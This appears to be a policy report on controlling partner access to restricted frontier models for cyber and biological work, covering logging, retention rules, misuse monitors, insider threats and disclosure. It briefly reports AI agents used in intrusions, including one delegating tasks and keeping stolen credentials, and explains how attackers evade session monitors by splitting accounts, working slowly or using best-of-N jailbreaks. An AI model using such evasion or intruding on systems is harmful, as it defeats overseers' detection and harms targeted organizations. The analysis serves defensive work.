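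| Partners | At least one compromise, 1% risk each | At least one compromise, 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Both rates in the table are illustrative, since the few known cases can't support an estimate. Cutting each partner's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% still leaves a program of 200 partners with an 18% chance every year, or about 63% over five years. To keep the program's yearly chance below 5%, each partner would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,900.

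The assumption that break-ins at different partners are independent is surely wrong to some degree. Many partners use the same few cloud platforms and login providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Okta, and a break-in at one of these could expose dozens of partners at once. The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025 affected many companies in this way.

Shared weaknesses can make compromises rarer but much larger. Suppose 200 partners fall into four groups of 50, and everyone in a group fails together with a 1% chance per year. The chance of any compromise in a year is then about 4%, but it would involve at least 50 partners. The expected number of compromised partners is two per year, the same as if each partner independently had a 1% chance of failing. In practice, partners have both shared and independent risks, and attackers increase the danger by looking for the weakest partner and moving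 on to the next when they fail.

A developer can lower the 87% figure by giving fewer partners direct access. If 150 of the 200 could work from finished findings instead, only 50 could expose the model, and at the same 1% risk per partner, the chance of at least one compromise would fall to about 39%. The developer should still plan for an eventual break-in among those 50. Seat caps and rate limits restrict how much an intruder can do with the model before someone closes the account, though they may not prevent the break-in.

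## Logging use and detecting misuse

Seat caps and short-lived credentials limit the damage from a break-in, but someone still has to notice the break-in. Detection was slow in two of the known cases from 2026. The Discord group reportedly used Mythos for two weeks, and a Claude model's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had the transcript. Developers therefore need good records of what partners do with a model, and someone has to review them. In 2026, developers and their customers argued mostly about who should keep these records and who may read them.

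### What a useful record contains

Since the Discord group's prompts looked harmless, a useful record has to cover more than prompts. It contains at least the following.

| Entry | Question it answers | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which person sent the request? | Mainly the partner |
| Credential | Which key, token or login did they use? | The developer |
| Device and internet address | Was it the partner's laptop or a stranger's? | The partner for the device, both for the address |
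| Prompt and output | What did the user ask for and receive? | Both |
| Tool calls | What did the agent run, and against which system? | The partner; the developer sees what passes through the model |
| Approvals | Who authorized the test and its targets? | The partner |
| Time | Does the request fit the dates of the job? | Both |

The developer and the partner each hold part of the record. The developer can see that someone used an API key at 3 a.m. to request an exploit for a mail server, but only the partner knows whether a client had hired it to attack that server that night. To combine their records, they need a shared identifier for each request.

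The partner's half of the logs may be incomplete or may not exist. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns customers that logging is off by default on Bedrock, its service offering models from several companies. Anthropic's Compliance API feeds account activity into a customer's security tools, but on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for software developers, the feed covers only some activity and leaves out prompts and responses.

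The record also has to withstand an intruder or insider who wants to erase it. A common method gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes or removes an entry, the later hashes no longer match. A skilled insider could recompute them all, so the partner should send the newest hash to the developer every hour or so. The developer can later use it to check, without reading any prompts, that nobody has rewritten the record up to that point.

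How long to keep logs depends on their purpose. Thirty days of logs would have covered the Discord group's two weeks, but not the seven months it took to find the January intrusion. Prompts and outputs are dangerous to store because they can include working exploits for flaws that nobody has repaired. A reasonable compromise is to keep them briefly, and to keep records of users, credentials, times and hashes for a year or more.

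### Misuse spread over sessions and accounts

Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated checks examine each exchange on its own, so they miss misuse that is visible only across several exchanges. Suppose one account is used to ask how a hospital's brand of firewall stores its settings, and another is used to ask for a program that reads such files. Either request could be routine. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which two conversations each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

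Real attacks also have this structure. Anthropic's September threat report documented an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Someone using a partner's stolen key is even harder to spot, because each request may look like the partner's normal work.

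Examining an account's sessions together can make misuse detection much more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor flags 1% of ordinary sessions and 30% of the sessions in an attack, and that a flag on one session doesn't make a flag on the next more likely. Acting on every flag would disturb one honest session in 100 and still miss most of the attack sessions. If the monitor instead raised an alarm only when it had flagged at least three of 20 sessions from the same account, an honest account would set off a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who used one account for all 20 sessions would set off an alarm about 96% of the time.

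An attacker can defeat this count by using 20 accounts for one session each, so the monitor also has to link accounts that share, for example, an address or a target. An attacker can also wait until earlier sessions drop out of the record.

The calculation is too optimistic for penetration testers, whose legitimate work routinely resembles an attack. If the monitor flags 30% of a tester's ordinary sessions too, counting flags can't distinguish the tester from a thief. The monitor would instead have to look for a change, such as an unfamiliar address or a new kind of target, or compare the request with the approvals in the partner's record.

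### The 30-day rule and its critics

Anthropic accepted the case for reviewing exchanges together and made such review a condition of using its strongest models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, which include Fable, are kept for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on before they could use these models.

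By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

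The rule upset customers who had made promises that depended on ZDR. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that some teams had chosen Bedrock because data never left their cloud. A company that let Anthropic store its data might have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. In regulated industries, the law or internal rules may also limit who can see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because it would have had to expose its private questions. Anthropic wrote in August that the rule would "be unpopular".

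Customers also worry about who else could obtain stored records. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to keep even conversations that users had deleted, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because the company had never held their data.

These objections matter for security as well as privacy. Storing thirty days of prompts from every partner would put exploits and unrepaired flaws from banks, software companies and power grids in one place, where a thief could take them without needing the model. But without stored records, a stolen key might go unnoticed as long as each of the thief's requests looked ordinary. The 30-day period is harder to defend. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs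 stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued only that it needs to store data for a meaningful period.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI responded on August 19 by previewing a system meant to find patterns across exchanges while preserving zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI also keeps API records for up to 30 days by default, but it lets approved customers opt out, and it wanted to keep offering that option for its most advanced models.

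OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how Private Safety Processing works for a ZDR customer:

1. The customer's prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems analyze related exchanges for signs of misuse, or of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.
3. If they find something, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
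4. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to take action against the account.
5. The customer can investigate in its own records and appeal. It may choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations, but OpenAI's staff can't open them otherwise.

OpenAI was also developing a version for content stored on its own servers and encrypted with keys that the customer controls. By late November, OpenAI listed Private Safety Processing among the data controls in its developer documentation. Customers who want to use it with ZDR must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

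### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar system, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options that a customer can turn on separately: storage in its own cloud account, encryption with its own keys, and fully automated review. With all three on, the system works as follows:

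1. Prompts and responses go into the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's keys and access rules. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. When they find a worrying pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
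4. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the conversations in its own storage.
5. The customer decides what to do.

Anthropic runs misuse detection for its direct customers, and the cloud provider runs it for customers on Bedrock and Google's cloud. The main features of the old rule and the two new systems compare as follows.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
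|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI |
| Who sees a flag | Approved reviewers | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
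| Who can act on it | Anthropic | The customer | The customer and OpenAI |

The last two rows show the most important difference. OpenAI always learns that something has happened and can act on it. Anthropic announced only that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". It did not mention alerting its own staff or being able to suspend an account because of a flag, so the new layer of detection appears to inform only the customer. Anthropic still screens individual requests and can close accounts for other reasons.

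In both systems, the developer's employees can't see the conversations, but its software must decrypt them to look for patterns. Before OpenAI published a technical white paper, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* complained that neither company had explained how this worked or published an independent audit. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds confidential computing and remote attestation infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these technologies could give customers stronger proof of how a system handles their data than a written policy does. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

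It is also unclear how far back Anthropic's system looks. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain, while The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. If a partner could delete everything after two days, an attacker could evade detection by working slowly.

A thief who uses keys from two partners is harder to detect, because each partner stores only its half of the evidence. OpenAI could at least notice two alerts of the same kind in the same week.

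### Availability at the end of 2026

Anthropic had aimed to make its system broadly available in the fall, but it was not generally available in early December. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. But according to Pogorelec, the release is a public beta for eligible organizations and doesn't yet support Microsoft's Foundry. Anthropic warned on the request form for its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* that filling it in did not guarantee access.

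In the meantime, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1. On Bedrock, this exception lasts through December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep the traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what the automated systems flag.

The exception is riskier for restricted models. Some cyber partners can keep ZDR for Mythos 5.2, so they currently get less monitoring than an ordinary business that uses Fable with retention on. Anthropic itself argued that checking exchanges one at a time is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse.

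### About 100 false alarms for each real case

Whoever receives the flags will find that most are false. Suppose all the partners in a program together run 100,000 sessions in a week, and one of them is malicious. A good monitor detects 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest ones. It will raise about 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alarms, and it has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious session. The probability that any particular flag is real is therefore

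0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

The monitor is accurate, but honest sessions are so much more common that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than the one real case. Detecting 99% of malicious sessions would raise the probability that a flagged session is malicious only to about 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as the table shows for a monitor that still detects 90%.

| Honest sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms per week | Chance that a flag is real |
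|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 47% |

A developer therefore shouldn't close accounts automatically when a flag appears. At the 0.1% rate, automatic closure would interrupt about 100 honest sessions each week to stop at most one bad one, and some of the people cut off might be responding to an attack. A person has to review each flag first. If each review takes 15 minutes, the whole program needs about 25 hours of review a week, which is manageable.

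If each partner reviewed only its own flags, its reviewers would rarely see real misuse. With 200 partners of equal size, each would get a false alarm about every two weeks and a correctly flagged malicious session about once every four years. A reviewer would on average dismiss more than 100 false alarms before seeing a real case, and might by then have stopped looking carefully. A developer that reviewed every partner's flags would see a real case almost every week and could learn what one looks like.

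However, the partner can often judge a flag much faster. For example, it would know that strange traffic on a Tuesday night was a planned test, while the developer might need days of correspondence to find out. Ideally, the partner would explain its own flags and the developer would compare flags across the program.

### When only the partner sees the flag

Sending flags to the partner works well when someone has stolen a credential, because the partner is also a victim and wants the thief out. The partner can ask the engineer who holds the credential whether they sent the flagged requests, then revoke the credential and search its own network.

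Having an organization review its own flagged requests works badly when the misuse comes from inside. The person best qualified to judge a suspicious exploit request is often the head of the red team, who may also have made the request. Even if the flag goes to someone else, a small firm may have only a few people who understand it, and they probably work together closely.

Honest managers may also prefer to keep quiet. If they report that an employee misused the model, the firm could lose its access and some of its clients, while staying silent may have no consequences. The defense contractor MORSECORP kept quiet about its false security score for 11 months. A partner could do the same with a flag that no one else knows about.

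The best reply is that regulated firms are used to this kind of responsibility. Banks have long monitored their own staff, and their reviewers already have the training and clearance to read confidential material. Banks also answer to regulators, who can ask what happened to an alert. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said that keeping custody of the data while Anthropic handles detection lets the bank meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators. An outside reviewer without clearance might be unable to read the flagged conversation, and then nobody could judge the flag.

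This is convincing for a large bank, but much less so for a small penetration-testing firm with no compliance department. Anthropic designed the system with help from a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every systemically important US bank, and Help Net Security describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. The confidentiality rules they cite also concern who may read a record, and don't in themselves require anyone to tell Anthropic, or the maker of the vulnerable software, about a misused exploit.

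### Splitting the work

A developer can leave the data with the partner and still make it hard for the partner to hide a misuse flag. OpenAI's signal, which gives a flag's category and severity, is a useful start, but it reveals little about a red team because "cyber, high severity" describes both a crime and the team's ordinary work. OpenAI would have to rely on the partner's explanation or risk suspending an honest customer.

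Under an escalation process, the partner would review each flag first and have, say, three working days to close it. To close a flag, someone outside the team that made the request would have to give a reason and name the approved job the request belonged to. The developer would automatically receive any flag still open after that deadline, and the most severe flags immediately. The developer could then ask to see the conversation, or suspend the credential until the partner responded.

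A dishonest partner could still close every flag with a plausible reason. The developer should see how many flags each partner closes, how quickly and on what grounds, and ask for the evidence behind a random few. If one firm dismisses all its flags within a minute while similar firms take an hour, the developer can notice this without reading any prompts and look more closely. Reading the conversations would require the partner's agreement, normally through a right of inspection in the contract.

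OpenAI already has a form of escalation called Safety Retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store conversations that its systems flag, and its staff may read them. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. Notice is fair to an honest company and may deter misuse, but it also gives a dishonest one a chance to stop or move elsewhere. Safety Retention would work better against a single insider if the notice went only to someone outside the insider's team.

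Anthropic could get a similar result by not offering fully automated review to its Red Team and Specialized tiers. Many of the objections to retention came from companies that wanted to use Fable for ordinary business and would put legal files and patient data in their prompts. Restricted access already runs in a separate workspace, and a red team can usually keep such files out of it. The red team's prompts would still reveal flaws in the partner's systems, so the partner could store the records itself and let Anthropic's reviewers open only the flagged ones. A bank might reasonably dislike even this arrangement, but it could keep full zero data retention for its lawyers and accept closer monitoring of the few dozen people who can use Mythos to develop exploits.

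## Preventing misuse by a partner's own staff

A penetration tester who wants an exploit to sell can ask the model for one, and the request looks just like the tester's ordinary work. The same is true of a virologist who asks about viruses. Insiders also often know what would raise an alarm. Honest use and misuse may differ only in what the person later does with the answer, which the developer can't observe.

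The two cases below come from exploit development and research on dangerous pathogens, the fields where restricted models are used, though neither case involved an AI model.

### Peter Williams and the Trenchant exploits

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris that finds unknown flaws in software and writes exploits for them. Trenchant sells these exploits only to the US government and selected allies. Williams admitted taking eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The criminal charge, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), dates the thefts from April 2022 to June 2025.

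Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Sydney and Washington and moved it to a personal computer, where he removed anything that pointed to him or his employer. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) takes these details from the statement of facts filed with his guilty plea. He signed a separate contract for each tool as "John Taylor", and in one case promised at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

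Trenchant apparently didn't discover the thefts itself. In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had gone online from a device that was supposed to stay offline. In February 2025 Williams suspended one of his developers, whom the company later fired. The developer learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it, and said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits.

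The FBI was running its own investigation. On July 2, 2025, Williams told agents that the most likely thief was someone with network access who had copied the code onto a phone or external drive. He had sent the Russian broker the eighth tool days earlier. On August 6 the agents showed him payment receipts, his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. Zetter Zero Day lists only evidence about the sales and nothing from Trenchant's own logs.

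Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department put his employer's loss at $35 million. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that Williams himself gave the same figure for just two of the tools, and that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

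Neither sum covers the harm to anyone attacked with the exploits, which isn't publicly known. US officials say the broker resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorized user, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams's lawyer argued that Williams had chosen the tools least likely to do harm. But Williams sold at least one more tool after learning that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold.

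### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at USAMRIID, the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the evidence against him was never tested at trial.

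The FBI traced the spores genetically to a flask called RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and kept. In the weeks before the mailings, fourteen people had access to the rooms where he stored it. According to prosecutors, only Ivins had spent long evenings there alone without a good reason.

The National Research Council also reviewed the science at the FBI's request. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link to the flask weaker than prosecutors had stated. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but didn't prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility investigators had not rigorously explored. The review also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time was needed to make the powder, which could have taken anywhere from two or three days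 to several months. This weakens the case against Ivins based on his expertise and his evenings in the laboratory. The National Research Council took no view on his guilt and didn't assess the rest of the evidence, such as his emails.

The laboratory's weaknesses are clear whether or not Ivins was guilty. Army auditors and a team from Sandia National Laboratories separately examined security at Fort Detrick in 2002. Their findings, described in ProPublica's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty, Many Had Access to Anthrax*, suggest that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have walked out with a few drops of anthrax, enough to grow more.

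| Control | At Trenchant | At Fort Detrick |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | No internet connection, but Williams carried the code out on a drive | Key cards and vaccination rules, but authorized staff could work alone at night |
| Records | Williams could see all activity and logs on the network | Ivins kept the flask's log, and investigators found 14 withdrawals missing from it |
| Screening | Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency | New staff could start before their background checks were finished |
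| Investigation | Williams oversaw the company's inquiry | Ivins advised the FBI in the early stages |

Most of these controls keep outsiders away. At both organizations, a trusted person could handle the material alone, could access or influence the records, and then helped investigate the loss.

### What background checks miss

Williams would probably have passed almost any check at hiring. He had served in the Australian air force reserves, and in his intelligence job he reportedly helped certify products for classified networks. He began stealing about six years after he joined a company that later became part of Trenchant. He told the court he had suffered from depression and burnout, while prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury. Under either explanation, the cause developed after he was hired. Even a later check of his finances might have found little, because he earned more than $775,000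 in 2024 and could plausibly afford a Porsche.

A federal judge authorized a panel, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. The panel concluded that information that should have disqualified him was "readily available in the medical record", Good Morning America reported. It recommended that employees consent to the release of such records as a condition of a security clearance, according to The Washington Times (2011).

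The panel's findings are a poor basis for a screening test. It studied only one man, Ivins, whom the FBI had already named as the killer. A critical blog post, emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), points out that panel member Gregory Saathoff had consulted on the FBI's investigation. It also mocks one of the supposed warning signs, question marks that Ivins had put on a form in 1987. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to derive a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed one exists.

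Suppose 10 of 10,000 people with access to a dangerous model would misuse it, and a review of medical histories flags seven of them along with 10% of everyone else. The review would flag 1,006 people, 999 of them harmless. It could also discourage staff from seeking treatment, which would make everyone less safe.

Background checks are worth requiring because they still catch false identities, invented careers and some relevant convictions. A developer can easily improve the timing by requiring partners to finish the check before a person's first login, then repeat it every few years and whenever that person moves into a job with wider access. CBS News reported that the Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

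### Giving each person less

Anthropic advises partners to assign access on a need-to-know basis, so that people can reach only what their current work requires. Red teamers get the Red Team tier, only the small group whose work is still blocked at that tier gets the Specialized tier, and employees who do no security work get no access. A partner could go further by granting access for one job and one set of targets, then revoking it when the job ends.

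Seniority is a bad reason to give someone access to a restricted model. Williams, Trenchant's general manager, had "super user" rights over its secure network, though someone in that job would seldom need to open exploit code. Managers can approve budgets and read finished reports without an account on the model.

Narrow access also protects innocent people when something goes missing. In 2002 it became widely known that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the Army laboratory. While he worked there, he had virtually unrestricted access to the same strain of anthrax, and in 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against it. The FBI eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. If everyone had been able to enter those rooms, he would have found it much harder to clear his name.

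### Requiring a second person

Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out certain tasks alone. If a tester in a cyber program asks for a working exploit against an unpatched flaw, for example, a colleague would check the target and the client's authorization, then approve the request from a separate account. The tester shouldn't choose the approver, and the approver shouldn't report to the tester, because subordinates may find it hard to refuse their boss, as Williams's would have.

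The anthrax investigation offers some evidence that not letting staff work alone helps prevent misuse. Ivins had sent spores from RMR-1029 to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where 42 people entered the room that held them. Researchers there never worked alone. On the only four nights when anyone stayed late, two employees were present, and the pair changed each night. The U.S. Department of Justice gave this as one of its main reasons for ruling the laboratory out. But this is only one laboratory, and nobody knows whether any of its staff would have stolen spores if they had worked alone.

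Partners would have time for two-person approval only on the riskiest tasks. If 20 testers each made 10 exploit requests a day and each approval took five minutes, approving them all would take about 17 hours a day. If only one request in 50 concerned an unpatched flaw, approving those would take 20 minutes a day.

Requiring approval for requests would not by itself have stopped Williams, because he stole the exploits after Trenchant had created them for good reasons. The rule would also have had to cover copying the exploits, and Trenchant would have had to enforce it even against someone with super-user rights.

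Anthropic does not list two-person approval among its controls for any tier. A developer could build it into its own platform, so that the model refuses certain tasks until a second person approves them with a security key. The developer could then confirm that two accounts were involved, but not that the second person had read the request.

### Who reviews the records

The people who use a restricted model shouldn't be able to change its logs or decide which alerts to close. In the upper tiers, Anthropic counts every administrator as a user, presumably because administrators can grant themselves access. A partner should therefore appoint administrators from outside the red team and have someone else review the administrators' activity. This separation matters more if only the partner receives misuse flags.

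Ivins's log of the flask contained an arithmetic error of 100 milliliters, and investigators eventually found about 220 milliliters that it did not account for. A second person who compared the log with the flask every month might have caught the discrepancy years earlier. The discrepancy would not have proved theft, since researchers had used some of the spores in experiments without recording it. Monthly checks also would not have caught someone who took a few drops and grew more, and the Sandia team warned that better inventories would do little to reveal such a theft. Digital files are even harder to account for, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

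When a partner suspects a leak, nobody who had access to the leaked material should run the inquiry. At Trenchant, someone other than Williams investigated, but that person reported to him. A small firm may have no independent person, in which case the developer or an outside specialist should run the inquiry.

### Watching for changes in behavior

Behavioral monitoring compares what people do with their own past or with what their colleagues do. The laboratory's key-card records allow an unusually detailed comparison. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent about nine hours in the restricted rooms outside normal working hours, or roughly an hour and a quarter a month. In September he spent 31 and a half hours there, about 25 times that monthly average, an increase that a simple automated rule could have flagged.

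A supervisor who asked Ivins in September 2001 why he went there, before anyone knew of an attack, might have accepted the explanation he later gave investigators, that he wanted to get away from a difficult home life. Investigators chose this measure after they had a suspect and the dates of the mailings. A manager who looks for every kind of unusual behavior will find far more innocent examples, such as a tester who works all night because a client is under attack.

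Williams would have been harder to notice because he took only eight components in three years and knew how to copy code without setting off the company's alarms. A block on portable drives might have worked better than monitoring, as long as Williams couldn't switch it off himself.

Research on insiders doesn't show how much any of these measures helps. The Sandia report cited research published in 2001 by the National Defense University, which counted 11 occasions when terrorists or similar groups got biological agents from legitimate collections, three of them research or medical laboratories. These cases show that the danger is real. But neither that study nor the reviews of Fort Detrick and Ivins compared organizations that used a measure with similar ones that didn't, so they can't be used to estimate what share of thefts the measure would prevent. They also cover only incidents that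 were discovered.

When an alert flags an employee, the partner should talk to them and check the records before punishing them. Trenchant's fired developer and Hatfill both came under suspicion for things they apparently hadn't done.

### Leavers and people who speak up

Promptly closing the accounts of people who leave is probably the cheapest measure. The Sandia team found that Fort Detrick's personnel database still listed 80 people who had left the Army laboratory and omitted 213 who worked there. A separate roster listed 56 people who had left. The team didn't treat the conflicting lists as proof of a security hole, but an organization that doesn't know who works for it can't reliably close the accounts of those who leave.

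A partner can connect its login system to its personnel records, so that staff lose access when their employment ends. As a safeguard that doesn't depend on those records, a developer can end each person's access every 90 days unless a manager renews it. Access should also stop as soon as someone comes under serious suspicion. After the FBI searched Ivins's house in November 2007, the Army barred him from working with the strain used in the attacks. It didn't suspend his access to all laboratories until March 2008, after he had failed to report an accident promptly.

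Colleagues may notice what software can't, but they need a safe way to report it. Relatives and co-workers may have been reluctant to report Ivins's behavior, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008). At Trenchant, an employee who suspected Williams, the head of the company, would have needed someone else to report to. A developer can give a partner's staff a confidential address for reports and promise to treat a partner that reports a problem early more leniently than one that hides it. It can't protect an employee from being fired, because that protection depends on the partner and local law.

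### Requirements that work abroad

A background check that is lawful in one country may be illegal in another. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a private employer may process criminal-record data only where EU or national law authorizes it. Employees' consent doesn't easily solve this, because people who fear for their jobs can't freely refuse. In Germany, a company with a works council representing its employees generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. US law restricts the medical questions employers can ask, so an ordinary testing firm can't simply copy the psychiatric screening that the Army uses for its laboratory staff.

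A developer that demands the same checks everywhere will exclude honest partners or encourage them to sign attestations they can't legally fulfill. It can instead set minimum checks and ask for other controls where the law forbids some of them.

| Measure | What a developer can require | How it can check from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | A defined check, as far as local law allows, before the first login | A dated confirmation from the screening company, without the findings |
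| Need-to-know | Named users for each job | Compare active accounts with the list |
| Two-person approval | A second login for specified tasks | Enforce it on the platform |
| Separate log review | A reviewer outside the user's team | Compare account roles with the organization chart, and interview the reviewer |
| Behavioral monitoring | Monitoring of the restricted workspace only, with notice to staff | Run it on the developer's own servers |
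| Removal of leavers | Access that ends unless a manager renews it | Enforce it on the platform |
| Reporting channel | A contact outside the user's chain of command | Send a test report, and ask a few employees whether they know the contact |

The measures that a developer can enforce on its own platform also require the least private information about staff, so a partner in Munich can use two-person approval as easily as one in Texas. Two-person approval is harder for someone who works alone, such as an independent researcher with Defense Access, who has no colleague to approve a request. The developer would then have to provide the second person or keep the riskiest tasks out of that tier.

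## Keeping dangerous outputs contained

A developer can close a partner's account in seconds, but it can't retrieve what the model has already written. A tester who has read about an unpatched flaw may remember it, and a biological protocol can fit on a few printed pages. Peter Williams used a portable drive to take Trenchant's exploits.

### From the model's answer to a patch

The best-documented example is Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that many companies build into their products. Anthropic (2026) describes the process on its public disclosure dashboard. Its models identify suspected flaws. Anthropic sends some of these to one of six outside security firms, whose staff try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the software's maintainers. Others go straight to the maintainers without this check.

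| Stage | Who holds the finding | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The user, and the developer if it stores responses | Login controls and encrypted storage |
| Triage | The security firm that checks it | The firm's own security and its contract |
| Report | The maintainer, and sometimes an outside coordinator | A private channel, until the disclosure deadline |
| Patch released | Anyone who compares the old code with the new | A delay before full details come out |
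| Details published | Everyone | Only the patch, where users have installed it |

At each stage more people get a copy, and those who already had one don't have to give it up. The maintainers never applied to an access program, and the developer can't sensibly demand audits and background checks from them, because they are the ones who can fix the code.

Attackers can also work out a flaw from what its patch changed. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The delay gives users time to update, but it won't stop an attacker who can read the patch.

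If no patch appears, a deadline limits how long the flaw stays secret. The usual limit in the software industry is 90 days. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, it will be 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) attributes the shorter deadline to AI, which makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw, but a shorter deadline may expose details before an overworked maintainer has finished the repair.

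These deadlines cover flaws that Anthropic itself finds. A Glasswing partner that finds one in another company's product must follow "responsible-disclosure norms", which leave more room for interpretation.

### The stock of unfixed flaws

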